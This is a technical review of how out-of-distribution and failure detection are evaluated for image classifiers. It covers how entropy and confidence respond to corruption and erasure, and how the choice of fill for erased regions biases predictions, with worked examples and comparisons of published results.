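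Failure detection aims only to identify when the classifier is wrong, so it avoids the question of class membership. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most papers on OOD detection give detecting classifier errors as their main purpose, but then test whether a score finds "outliers". For covariate shift, they consider that label highly subjective, because nobody has settled how much variation makes an image an outlier. They propose a failure label instead, which is 1 if the predicted class differs from the true one and 0 otherwise. An image of a new class is then always a failure, since every available answer is wrong, while an erased image is a failure only if the classifier gets it wrong.

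Viviers and colleagues describe a criterion by Averly and Chao under which the decision to reject an image depends on the model in use. *TrustLoRA* (2025) takes the same approach to shifted images and aims to reject only the misclassified ones. It also notes that, in practice, correctly classified shifted images are hard to tell apart from images of new classes.

### The same score under each convention

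Suppose a researcher erases part of each of 100 test images. The classifier gets 50 of them wrong, and an uncertainty score flags 60, including 45 of the 50 errors.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Correctly classified | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Nothing in these counts changes from one convention to the next, but the verdict on the score does.

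| Convention | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift detection | 60 flagged | 40 not flagged | Detects 60% of OOD images |
| Full-spectrum detection | 40 not flagged | 60 flagged | False alarms on 60% of in-distribution images |
| Failure detection | 45 errors flagged, 35 correct answers let through | 5 errors missed, 15 correct answers flagged | Catches 90% of errors, with false alarms on 30% of correct answers |

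A perfect score would flag all 100 images under shift detection, none under full-spectrum detection and exactly the 50 errors under failure detection. The conventions differ in which images should be flagged, so a change that improves a score under one can make it worse under another.

Two of the verdicts also need a comparison group that is not in the table. A 60% detection rate is no better than chance if the score also flags 60% of clean images. False alarms on 60% of erased images are more tolerable if the score flags nearly every image of a new class than if it flags only half of them.

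In failure detection, the labels change with the classifier. Suppose a better network misclassifies only 20 of the same images, and the score flags the same 60, including all 20 errors. The score then catches 100% of errors but raises false alarms on 40 of the 80 correct answers, or 50%. The other two verdicts stay the same.

Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method that changes the classifier also changes its own test in this way, and could even score better by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to detect. They therefore recommend a measure that includes the classifier's accuracy. It is the error rate among the images the system still answers, averaged over all flagging thresholds. At the threshold in the table, the original network answers 40 images and gets 5 wrong, an error rate of 12.5%. If it answered all 100, the rate would be 50%.

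### What the training data contains

Whether an erased image lies outside the training distribution is partly a question of fact, not just of convention. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) in earlier work and proposed one. Slightly simplified, a new distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls on image-label pairs that have zero probability under the training distribution. Applying this definition to erasure gives three cases.

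**The training set contains the same erasures.** Let a fraction $\pi$ of the training images pass through the corruption model, so that

$$p_{\text{train}} = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{clean}} + \pi\,p_{\text{erased}} .$$

If a fraction $\pi$ of the training images are erased, any set of images that has probability $\delta$ among the erased ones has probability at least $\pi\delta$ in training. This is above zero even if $\pi$ is only 0.01, so the erased images are in-distribution. A network may still handle them badly because it was trained on few examples. The argument covers only the corruption model used in training, so including images with grey squares doesn't make images with black stripes in-distribution.

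The erasure is visible and absent from the training images. Almost no clean photograph contains a perfectly uniform grey square of ten by ten pixels, so the erased photographs are out-of-distribution by the formal definition, even though all their classes are known. This conflicts with the same paper's benchmark rule, under which any image with a known class is in-distribution.

If an image is outside the clean data, those data alone don't determine its label probabilities. Someone who knows that a grey square in the image is an erasure can still calculate the right probabilities by averaging over the square's possible contents. The classifier can also still be right, since a square covering 1% of an X-ray at a random position will usually leave most of the heart visible. A program that searches for uniform grey blocks would detect these squares perfectly without providing any information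 about the classifier's errors.

**Erasing part of an image can produce an image that the clean data already contains.** For example, a black square on the empty background of a handwritten digit changes nothing. If 20 of 100 erased digits are unchanged, a score that flags all 100 must also flag the clean originals of those 20. An erased 7 that looks like a 1 is more harmful, because a detector that sees only the image must flag both it and the matching 1, or neither.

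The formal definition of OOD applies to pairs of image and label. An image that looks like a 1 but is labelled 7 never occurs in clean data, so the erased 7s, taken by themselves, are OOD. The detector in the same framework cannot find them because it receives only the image.

AUROC can hide this failure. Suppose we compare a clean collection containing equal numbers of 1s and 7s with erased copies of the same digits. A score that is high whenever the top bar is missing ranks every erased image above the intact 7s and level with the intact 1s. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.75, which looks like partial success at finding damage, but the score performs at chance among images that look like a 1.

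### Why erasure need not be covariate shift

Papers often call a corruption covariate shift because it preserves labels. *ImageNet-OOD* treats label preservation as going together with a fixed probability of the label given the image, but the two conditions are different. Label preservation means that each image keeps its label when it is damaged, while the probability depends on the mix of labels among images that look the same after the damage.

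For a label-preserving corruption, the damaged image $\tilde{x}$ depends on the label only through the original $x$. The label probabilities for a damaged image are then an average over the originals it could have come from:

$$p(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \int p(y \mid x)\; p(x \mid \tilde{x})\; dx, \qquad p(x \mid \tilde{x}) \propto q(\tilde{x} \mid x)\, p(x) .$$

The weights depend on the corruption model $q$, but they make no difference if every original that could have produced $\tilde{x}$ belongs to the same class. This is roughly true of mild noise and blur, where a person can still read the image, so the term "covariate shift" seldom causes trouble on the standard test sets. Erasure can turn originals from different classes into the same image. Changing how often erasure happens then changes the label probabilities for that image, as with the erased 7, even though each corrupted image keeps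 the label of its original.

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, prove a general version of this for data in which missing values become zeros. Their motivating example is a regional healthcare provider whose records listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, while public health data put the true share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had received the vaccine elsewhere, and their records looked the same as those of unvaccinated patients. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, a blank entry would mean something different, even if patients' health had not changed.

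Suppose two settings share the same underlying data but lose values at different rates. If the learner receives the mask as an extra input, the change between them is a covariate shift, provided that the mask is independent of the data or depends only on values that are never missing. If the learner doesn't receive the mask and values go missing at random, the change is in general not a covariate shift. It is also not a label shift, in which the frequency of each class changes but its appearance doesn't.

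Ignoring the difference can greatly increase prediction error. In one of their examples, the training data are complete and the outcome is a weighted sum of two correlated inputs plus noise. The weights are 3 and 1, and the correlation is chosen so that the first input's direct effect cancels its effect through the second. In the new setting, the first input is always missing and appears as zero. The predictor that was optimal on complete data now has a mean squared error of 10, while always guessing the average would give an error of 2, the variance of the outcome.

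Even when the learner is given the mask, that mask may never have occurred in training. The true label probabilities for it are then well defined, but the learner has no examples from which to learn them. Zhou and colleagues note that this lack of overlap remains a difficulty. A visible grey square that is new to the network poses the same problem. It can be a covariate shift in the strict sense and still lie entirely outside the training data.

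### Matching the convention to the decision

When the goal is to collect new classes, a partly blocked photograph of a known class is a false alarm, and full-spectrum detection measures the right thing. Suppose a wildlife camera takes 1,000 photographs, of which 10 show species missing from the training set and another 100 are partly blocked. A score that flags all 10 photographs of new species and 60 of the blocked ones gives a biologist 70 pictures to check, and only one in seven is useful. *ImageNet-OOD* also recommends keeping a separate test for new classes, because systems that continue to learn after deployment need to find them.

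A technician monitoring a sensor wants to know about mud on the lens even if the classifier still gets every image right, because the next object may be behind the mud. The 15 correctly classified images that the score flagged in the worked example are therefore useful warnings, and the score should be judged by how well it detects shift. Anthony and colleagues add that hospital metadata would not reveal artefacts such as ink, so the images have to be checked.

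A classifier's own confidence is a poor way to detect covariate shift, such as image corruption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that designers try to make a classifier's predictions insensitive to this shift, and the more they succeed, the less useful those predictions are for detecting it. A separate detector can respond to the shift without making the classifier less robust.

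A monitor can also pool many images, which helps when no single image shows the damage. In a clean stream with equal numbers of 1s and 7s, half the images have a top bar. If a fault erases the bar from a fraction $e$ of images, the share with a bar falls to $(1-e)/2$, so a share of 45% indicates that $e$ is 0.1. About 900 images are enough to put this drop three standard errors away from 50%. The estimate is valid only if the proportion of 7s stays the same, because extra 1s would also lower the share. Zhou and colleagues use the same idea more generally. When features go missing independently and at random, and the underlying data don't change, the relative frequencies of nonzero values in two settings are enough to determine the best predictor for the new one, without any new labels.

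If the classifier declines to answer on a flagged image and a person reviews it instead, the relevant quantity is the chance that the classifier is wrong, which favours failure detection. Anthony and colleagues object that a correct answer may be luck. When a grey strip hides the only difference between a 1 and a 7, a classifier that guesses is right half the time, so the failure label divides indistinguishable images into successes and failures. No score can reproduce that division, but the error rate over many such images is still 50%, so a score does best by ranking them all as risky. Luck makes the evaluation noisier without changing which ranking is best.

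The right number of images to send for review also depends on what mistakes cost. Let a review cost 1 unit and an undetected error cost $c$ units, and assume that the reviewer is always right. For the 100 erased images in the worked example, the total costs are:

| Policy | Total cost | $c = 1$ | $c = 4$ | $c = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every image | $50c$ | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| Review the 60 flagged images | $60 + 5c$ | 65 | 80 | 110 |
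| Review every erased image | $100$ | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Using the score costs least when an error costs between 1.33 and 8 times as much as a review. Below that range, it is better to answer every image, as an ideal full-spectrum detector would. Above it, the five missed errors cost more than the 40 reviews saved, so it is better to send every erased image to a person. A hospital above that range needs a detector for the erasure itself, even if it only wants to avoid wrong answers.

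## Do entropy and confidence track the loss of accuracy as corruption grows?

An uncertainty score can only prevent errors or reduce reviews if it rises when a classifier starts to fail. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues established the usual way to test this. They trained residual networks, a standard design for image classification, on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths, giving 80 damaged versions of each test set. Ideally, the networks would stay calibrated, with their predictions becoming less certain as accuracy fell.

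The team compared a single network with several methods for improving its uncertainty, including Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten networks. Another was temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a network's probabilities by one constant, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on clean images. Here are the expected calibration errors, as quartiles over the damaged test sets (a quarter of them have an error above the upper quartile):

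| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

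On the easier CIFAR-10 test sets, temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble. At the upper quartile, its calibration error rose eightfold to 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble. Good calibration on clean images therefore didn't carry over to badly damaged ones. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come simply from its size.

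The methods ranked differently on handwritten digits. When the team rotated or shifted MNIST digits, an approximate Bayesian method called variational inference did best by a wide margin, although it was the least accurate on clean digits. It was also difficult to get working on ImageNet. Results on damaged digits may therefore be a poor guide to results on photographs.

### Rising, rising enough, and ranking errors

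A claim that uncertainty "tracks" corruption can mean three different things, and studies often merge them:

- Average entropy rises as the damage grows.
- Confidence falls as far as accuracy does.
- Wrong answers still get higher uncertainty than right ones.

Suppose two networks, A and B, each classify 95% of clean images correctly in a two-class task, with a confidence of 0.96 on every image. Corruption then cuts the accuracy of both to 60%. Network A now outputs a confidence of 0.8 for every image, while network B outputs 0.9 when it is right and 0.65 when it is wrong.

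| Images | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Mean entropy (bits) | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 96% | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Damaged, network A | 60% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| Damaged, network B | 60% | 80% | 0.66 | 1 |

Entropy almost triples in both networks, so monitoring its average would reveal the damage. But confidence falls by 16 points while accuracy falls by 35, leaving both networks overconfident by 20 points on average. Unlike Network A, Network B is still useful for choosing which images a person should review, because it ranks every error as more uncertain than every correct answer.

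### Average uncertainty usually rises

In *Partially Stochastic Infinitely Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Meunier and colleagues (2024) tested four Bayesian networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with 17 kinds of corruption. Average entropy rose at every step from corruption level 2 to level 5 in all four networks, from 0.26 to 0.38 in the one with the lowest entropy and from 0.44 to 0.63 in the one with the highest. They list no accuracies beside these figures, so it is unclear whether the rise matched the loss of accuracy. The standard deviation between photographs within each level was more than twice the total rise. A monitor that averages many images could detect such a change, but the entropy of one photograph would be weak evidence of how damaged it is.

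More damage doesn't always bring more uncertainty. In *BEiTScore++*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) built a model that rates, from 0 to 1, how well a caption describes an image. It also outputs an interval meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time, and the interval's width measures the model's uncertainty. They blurred the images in 3,624 image-caption pairs. At blur level 10, the median width rose from about 0.40 to 0.45. At level 20, the intervals became narrower, and their widths varied much more from image to image.

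The average score fell as the blur increased. Gomes and colleagues think the strongest blur makes the model confident that the image and caption don't match, so it gives a low score with a narrow interval. Whether this is a mistake depends on which image the rating is for. The dataset's human ratings are for the undamaged images. If those ratings still count as correct after blurring, as in a label-preserving corruption, a heavily blurred image gives little evidence about the rating, so the interval should be wide. If the rating should instead reflect how well the caption describes the blurred image, a confident low score is reasonable.

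The change in average uncertainty also depends on which pairs are tested. People rated many pairs in the original collection zero, and blur could make the model even more confident about those. The team removed many of them before the test so that they wouldn't hide the rise in uncertainty. With the original mix, average uncertainty might rise less or even fall.

Other kinds of damage had smaller effects. Covering random patches, adding noise, compressing the image and warping it each widened the intervals by only 0.01 to 0.03 on average, and changing the contrast had no effect. A small increase for covered patches could be correct if the patches rarely hide anything the caption mentions, but the widths alone don't show whether that is the case.

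### The rise is often too small

A more recent test measures both accuracy and calibration. Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, propose an alternative to an ensemble that needs less computation. Each unit in a neural network normally passes its input through a fixed curve, called an activation function. In their method, each unit uses one of two similar curves, chosen at random on each run. Five runs on the same image give five slightly different predictions, which the method averages. Monte Carlo dropout instead switches units off, which discards some of what the network has computed.

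The comparison used CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian noise at three severities. Every method used a ResNet-18, which is a very small network by 2026 standards. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus the calibration error. It equals this sum if the network is overconfident at every confidence level, which is likely at the higher severities.

| Noise severity | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on mean confidence |
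|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.0% | 0.015 | 84.5% |
| 1 | Ensemble of five | 85.0% | 0.042 | 89.2% |
| 1 | Random activations | 84.0% | 0.040 | 88.0% |
| 3 | Monte Carlo dropout | 43.9% | 0.184 | 62.3% |
| 3 | Ensemble of five | 43.0% | 0.276 | 70.6% |
| 3 | Random activations | 43.1% | 0.202 | 63.3% |
| 5 | Monte Carlo dropout | 17.2% | 0.263 | 43.5% |
| 5 | Ensemble of five | 15.9% | 0.266 | 42.5% |
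| 5 | Random activations | 17.0% | 0.162 | 33.2% |

Between severities 1 and 3, the ensemble's accuracy fell by 42 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell by only about 19 points. Between severities 3 and 5, confidence fell about as much as accuracy, so the gap stopped growing, and with random activations it shrank. This is partly because accuracy on ten equally common classes can't fall much below 10%, so confidence can keep falling after accuracy levels off. A smaller calibration error at the highest severity doesn't mean that the predictions have become more useful.

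At severity 5, all three methods scored worse than a program that ignores the image and gives each class a probability of 10%. That program has a Brier score of 0.90 and a negative log-likelihood of 2.30, while the three methods had Brier scores between 1.01 and 1.09 and negative log-likelihoods between 2.98 and 4.01. They still got more images right than chance would, but they put too much probability on their wrong answers.

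These results also weaken the case for ensembles. Dropout had a lower calibration error than the ensemble at severities 1 and 3, and the two were nearly equal at severity 5. Ovadia and colleagues found the opposite for strong damage, but they pooled 16 kinds of corruption and used ten networks instead of five. The newer comparison covers only Gaussian noise and has no error bars, so it shows that an ensemble isn't always best, but not that dropout is better. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues also tested two other methods, which had accuracies below 30% even at severity 1. It's odd that one of them did so much worse than the ensemble, since it starts from an ordinary trained network of the same type. I would not give much weight to either method's results, and the table omits them.

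Confidence also lagged behind the loss of accuracy in a medical test. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, studied networks that mark brain tumours on MRI scans by classifying every point. They degraded 271 scans with noise, blur, uneven brightness and changes in intensity, and kept the original tumour outlines as the correct answer. They measured uncertainty only in and around the tumour, because the rest of the brain is easy to classify and including it would hide any problems.

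Under the most uneven brightness, a single network's overlap with the correct outline fell from 0.900 to 0.882, where 1 is perfect. Its average uncertainty (one minus confidence) rose by about 5%, while its calibration error rose by about 25%, from 0.077 to 0.096. The network was already overconfident on clean scans, and its uncertainty rose too little to match the additional errors.

Shet and colleagues also trained three networks from different random starting points and measured how much their probabilities varied at each point in the scan. This disagreement rose by 23% under severe uneven brightness and 31% under severe blur. Comparing these figures with the 5% rise for a single network somewhat overstates the ensemble's advantage, because they measured disagreement as a variance, which is a squared quantity. The standard deviation rose by about 11% and 14%, so disagreement was still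 clearly the more sensitive signal. But these are averages over many scans, and a change of this size may not be visible in a single patient's scan if disagreement varies a lot between patients.

### Errors can keep their rank

In the same brain-scan test, the AUROC for separating misclassified points from correct ones fell only from about 0.87 to 0.86. A radiologist could therefore still check the most uncertain points first, even after the stated confidences were no longer accurate.

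The number of missed errors can rise even when the AUROC stays the same. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of errors both before and after the damage. If the damage raises errors from 50 to 200 per thousand points, missed errors rise from 10 to 40. Someone who set the threshold on clean scans couldn't tell from the AUROC that more errors were being missed.

Shet and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each scan and then averaged across scans. This avoids mixing easy and difficult patients, but it means the result applies to finding errors within a scan, not to finding the scans with the most errors. They describe disagreement as the more sensitive sign that a scan is degraded (shift detection), although it became slightly worse at locating errors (failure detection) as the damage grew.

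Ovadia and colleagues tested how well confidence ranks answers by discarding those below a confidence threshold and measuring accuracy on the rest. On blurred photographs, high-confidence answers from ensembles and dropout were more accurate than those from the other methods. An ensemble can thus reduce overconfidence on average and also leave fewer errors among the answers a user would trust.

### Erasing more of the image

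Corruption strength in these tests is a setting for noise, blur or brightness, so it doesn't correspond to a fraction of erased pixels. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, came closer by sliding a square mask across CIFAR-10 images. They ran the classifier at each of $n$ positions and averaged the entropies:

$$H_{\text{slide}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i),$$

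where $p_i$ holds the class probabilities with the mask at position $i$. They wanted to detect adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. These turned out to be more sensitive to the mask than clean images.

The result for clean images is more relevant here. In the paper's example, a mask of seven by seven pixels, about 5% of the image, left the predicted class and its confidence largely unchanged wherever it was placed. This seems to be typical, because the method detected two kinds of attack with accuracies above 90% using a threshold of 0.1 bits for the average entropy. If half of the test images were clean, as in the paper's other tests, at least 80% of the clean images must have had an average below 0.1 bits, out of a possible 3.32.

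Averaging entropy over mask positions can hide the one position that matters. Suppose an image has 16 mask positions, and one of them covers the only feature that separates a cat from a dog. If the network outputs 50/50 there and is certain everywhere else, the average entropy is 1/16 of a bit, or about 0.06 bits. This is below the threshold, even though the entropy is right at every position. A map of the entropy at each position, which Li and colleagues also draw, would show the feature clearly.

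They tried masks of three, seven and nine pixels across, which cover about 1%, 5% and 8% of the image. They compared how well each size exposes adversarial examples, so the results don't show how entropy changes with the erased area. A simple calculation shows how it might change for an ideal classifier. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and an image contains $k$ separate cues, each enough to identify the class. A visible mask erases each cue independently with probability $f$, the erased share of the image. The classifier is certain unless all the cues are gone, so its average entropy is $3.32 f^k$ bits.

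| Erased share | Entropy with one cue | Accuracy with one cue | Entropy with five cues | Accuracy with five cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 95.5% | 0.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 1.66 | 55% | 0.10 | 97% |
| 80% | 2.66 | 28% | 1.09 | 71% |
| 95% | 3.16 | 14.5% | 2.57 | 30% |

With five cues, accuracy and entropy should barely change until more than half of the image is gone, so flat entropy under a 5% mask is not evidence of overconfidence. A useful test would need to erase much larger areas and report accuracy alongside entropy, because the same entropy curve can be right for one set of images and wrong for another. The shape of the mask would also matter, since a solid block tends to remove neighbouring cues together.

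Ovadia and colleagues measured uncertainty against the share of destroyed inputs, but with online advertisements instead of images. Their model predicted whether a user would click, using 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. They replaced each categorical value with a random token and raised the probability of replacement in steps. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels, but dropout overtook them once the probability exceeded 60%. Worse calibration caused most of the deterioration in the Brier score, so confidence did not reflect how much information was gone. A random token can look like a real entry, so the model may have had little sign that anything was missing, just as an image classifier has little sign of a black square on a black background.

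### Why settings fitted to clean images fail

Temperature scaling works on the raw class scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. It divides them all by a constant $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 spreads the probabilities out and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them, but neither changes the predicted class. The user picks the $T$ that gives the best probabilities on labelled clean images and then applies it to every later image.

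Damaged images may need a different value of $T$. Suppose a two-class network favours one class by a score difference of 4 on clean images, which gives a confidence of 98%, but is right only 88% of the time. Setting $T = 2$ lowers the confidence to 88%, which matches the accuracy. On damaged images, the score difference is 3 and the accuracy is 60%. Setting $T = 2$ lowers the confidence from 95% to 82%, which is still far too high. The correct value would be about 7.4, but that would lower the confidence on clean images to 63%, so no single value of $T$ works for both.

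Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. If a network is underconfident on clean data, the fitted $T$ is below 1, which raises confidence on all inputs, including damaged ones where confidence may already be too high. In the advertising test, temperature scaling increased the median calibration error from 0.097 to 0.113.

Conformal prediction has a similar weakness, because its threshold also comes from clean images. Suppose the threshold for 90% coverage includes every class with a probability of at least 0.2 in the prediction set. If damage makes the network give a wrong class a probability of 0.9 in 30% of images, the true class gets at most 0.1 in those images and is left out of the set, so coverage is at most 70%.

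Coverage can fail even when the network is as uncertain as it should be. If an image is completely blank and the ten classes are equally common, the correct output is a probability of 0.1 for each class. No class reaches the 0.2 needed for inclusion, so the prediction set is empty. Another conformal method adds classes in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold, and would keep nearly all ten if that threshold were close to 1.

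Scemama and Kapusta (2023), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage of Combining Split Conformal Prediction ...*, measured how much coverage changes when conformal thresholds fitted to 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images are applied to corrupted ones. For comparison, they also built prediction sets without conformal adjustment, adding classes until their total probability under the network exceeded 95%.

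On clean images, the simpler sets from an ordinary network contained the right class only 88% of the time. The conformal threshold corrected this by enlarging them from an average of 1.4 classes to 2.1, which also helped on corrupted images. The simpler sets from a network trained with an approximate Monte Carlo method contained the right class for 99% of clean images, more than necessary, so the conformal threshold shrank them from an average of 2.8 classes to 1.8. On strongly corrupted images, these smaller sets contained the right class about 20 percentage points less often than the original ones.

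Scemama and Kapusta conclude that a user who mainly wants to include the true class on unfamiliar images may do better without the conformal step if the network is already underconfident, though the sets will be larger on clean images. Underconfidence is separate from accuracy. The Monte Carlo network was among the least accurate on corrupted images, but its sets included the true class more often than the ordinary network's did.

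Coverage can fail even on undamaged images. Gomes and colleagues calibrated their caption intervals for 90% coverage, but the intervals from the main versions of their model covered only 59% to 83% of the human ratings on two collections that they had not used for training or calibration.

Fitting the threshold to damaged images solves the problem if those images have the same kinds of damage, in the same proportions, as the images the classifier will receive. Zaffran and colleagues' method does this for erased pixels by copying the test image's mask onto the labelled images. Noise or blur of unknown strength has no mask to copy, so the user would first have to estimate the damage.

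## Why does it matter what fills the erased region?

Anyone who copies a test image's mask onto labelled images has to copy the fill as well, because a network can make different predictions for the same image when the erased region is black and when it is grey. An ideal classifier would make the same prediction for both. If the region is recognisable as erased in both versions, either can be repainted to give the other, so they contain the same information about the class. The correct probabilities for both are the average over everything the region might have contained, so if a network's predictions differ, at least one is wrong.

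This argument also applies to random noise, because noise carries no information about the hidden pixels. It doesn't apply to blur, which keeps some of the hidden content, or to a plausible reconstruction, which hides that anything is missing.

### Holes that resemble crosswords

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) examines how networks respond when parts of an image are removed. Missingness bias is the distortion in a network's predictions caused by how pixels were removed rather than by the loss of what they showed.

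The team divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of the patches. They compared two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It needs a value for every pixel, so the team painted the removed patches black. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It processes the tokens as a set, so the team left out the tokens of the removed patches.

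When half of the patches were black, the ResNet's predictions shifted from a roughly even spread over the thousand classes towards a few, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. In one example, it labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The transformer labelled every version as a flatworm except one, which it labelled as a sea slug.

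Lost information doesn't explain these errors well. The ResNet changed its answers quickly even when the team removed the least important patches first. The team also used WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, to measure how closely each new answer was related to the original. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's predictions were largely unrelated to the image. The transformer's new answers stayed related to its old ones.

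The pattern of the holes matters as well as how much of the image they cover. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* plots accuracy against the share of the image erased and reports the area under the curve. For a ResNet-50 with black patches, this score was 0.340 when the most important patches were removed first and 0.181 when patches were removed in random order. Important patches tend to lie together, so removing them leaves one solid hole, while random removal leaves a maze-like pattern. Jain and colleagues similarly found a weaker bias with very large patches. A single large square can therefore remove more information than scattered patches and still disrupt a network's predictions less.

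### From a false cue to false confidence

Randomly placed squares are equally likely for every class, so their pattern should not affect the answer. But if a network is trained on clean photographs, the grids of black squares in its training data are mostly in pictures of crosswords, and treating such a grid as evidence of a crossword is correct for clean photographs.

Suppose the visible parts of a flatworm give "flatworm" a raw score of 8, while the other 999 classes score 0. Converting the scores to probabilities gives "flatworm" 75%, with an entropy of 3.3 bits. If the black squares then raise the score for "crossword puzzle" to 12, the network gives that wrong class a probability of 98%, and entropy falls to 0.24 bits even though there should be considerable doubt.

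Jain and colleagues did not measure this kind of entropy. Their "class entropy" describes the predicted labels over the whole dataset. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted class for image $i$, they calculate

$$H_{\text{class}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k \log r_k, \qquad r_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = k],$$

where $r_k$ is the share of the $N$ images labelled as class $k$. Predictive entropy instead belongs to a single image. The two can differ completely, as these hypothetical networks with a thousand classes show:

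| Output for erased images | Class entropy (bits) | Average predictive entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "crossword", with certainty | 0 | 0 |
| Always "crossword", but barely ahead of the other classes | 0 | Nearly 10 |
| Every class equally often, each time with certainty | Nearly 10 | 0 |

A fall in class entropy shows that the predictions are concentrating on a few labels, but it doesn't measure how confident those predictions are. This concentration isn't always a mistake. If 60% of scans are healthy and a fill hides everything, an ideal classifier should label every scan healthy, with a probability of 60%.

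The same caution applies to a measure in Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, which compares the predicted class frequencies before and after erasure:

$$\text{bias} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(r^{\text{erased}}\,\|\,r^{\text{clean}}\big) = \sum_k r_k^{\text{erased}} \log \frac{r_k^{\text{erased}}}{r_k^{\text{clean}}} .$$

If the ideal classifier labels 60% of intact scans healthy, it has a bias of 0.74 bits once the whole scan is hidden. In a clearer example of failure, a vision transformer detected a tumour in an intact brain scan, then changed its prediction to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible.

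### Black, grey, noise, blur and reconstruction

Jain and colleagues repeated their test with the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per image and a random colour for each pixel. The ResNet showed much the same bias with all of these fills. Individual results still depended on the colour. The team used LIME, a method that explains a prediction by erasing parts of the image and recording how the output changes. With eight different fill colours, the ResNet's explanations agreed with each other hardly more than random explanations would.

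A fill can also bias a classifier toward a particular wrong class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that ResNet-50 often labelled a blacked-out prairie grouse as a black grouse, a related bird. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that an average-grey fill barely changes pixels already close to the average, so it may not properly destroy their information.

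Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, compared four fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They cut out each bird along its outline, filled the hole, and recorded how often a standard classifier still named the right species:

| Fill | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
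| Reconstruction | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Grey and noise fills both hide the bird itself but leave its outline and the background, so an ideal classifier would be equally accurate on both. Because the two fills remove the same information, this network's lower accuracy with noise shows that noise disturbs it more.

Unlike other fills, blur preserves some of the hidden content. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs, the original class still had an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among a thousand classes. A network may therefore be right to stay fairly confident after blurring. Jain and colleagues also found a weaker bias with blur than with plain colours, though they themselves could often roughly identify the blurred images.

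*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a related effect inside a small vision transformer. The method searches for the few pixels that best preserve the network's internal summary of an image. Blurring the rest of the image instead of filling it with grey raised the average similarity to the full image's summary from 0.740 to 0.918 over ten images, where 1 is a perfect match. The search used a blurred fill, which favours blur in this comparison, and ten images is a small sample.

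A reconstruction avoids unnatural colours and usually removes the outline too. The network that draws it uses only the surrounding pixels, so the result contains no new evidence about what was hidden. But if the network invents a convincing Pomeranian face to fill the gap, the classifier may become confident about the breed because of it. Averaging over many varied reconstructions would avoid this.

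Reconstruction also depends on how much context is left. Agarwal and Nguyen's program worked well when it replaced a bird with background, but when it had only the bird and had to fill in the background, it added misplaced feathers and beaks. Filling the background with grey can also cause problems. In one photograph of a freight car, it reduced the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still visible.

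### Does the fill affect calibration?

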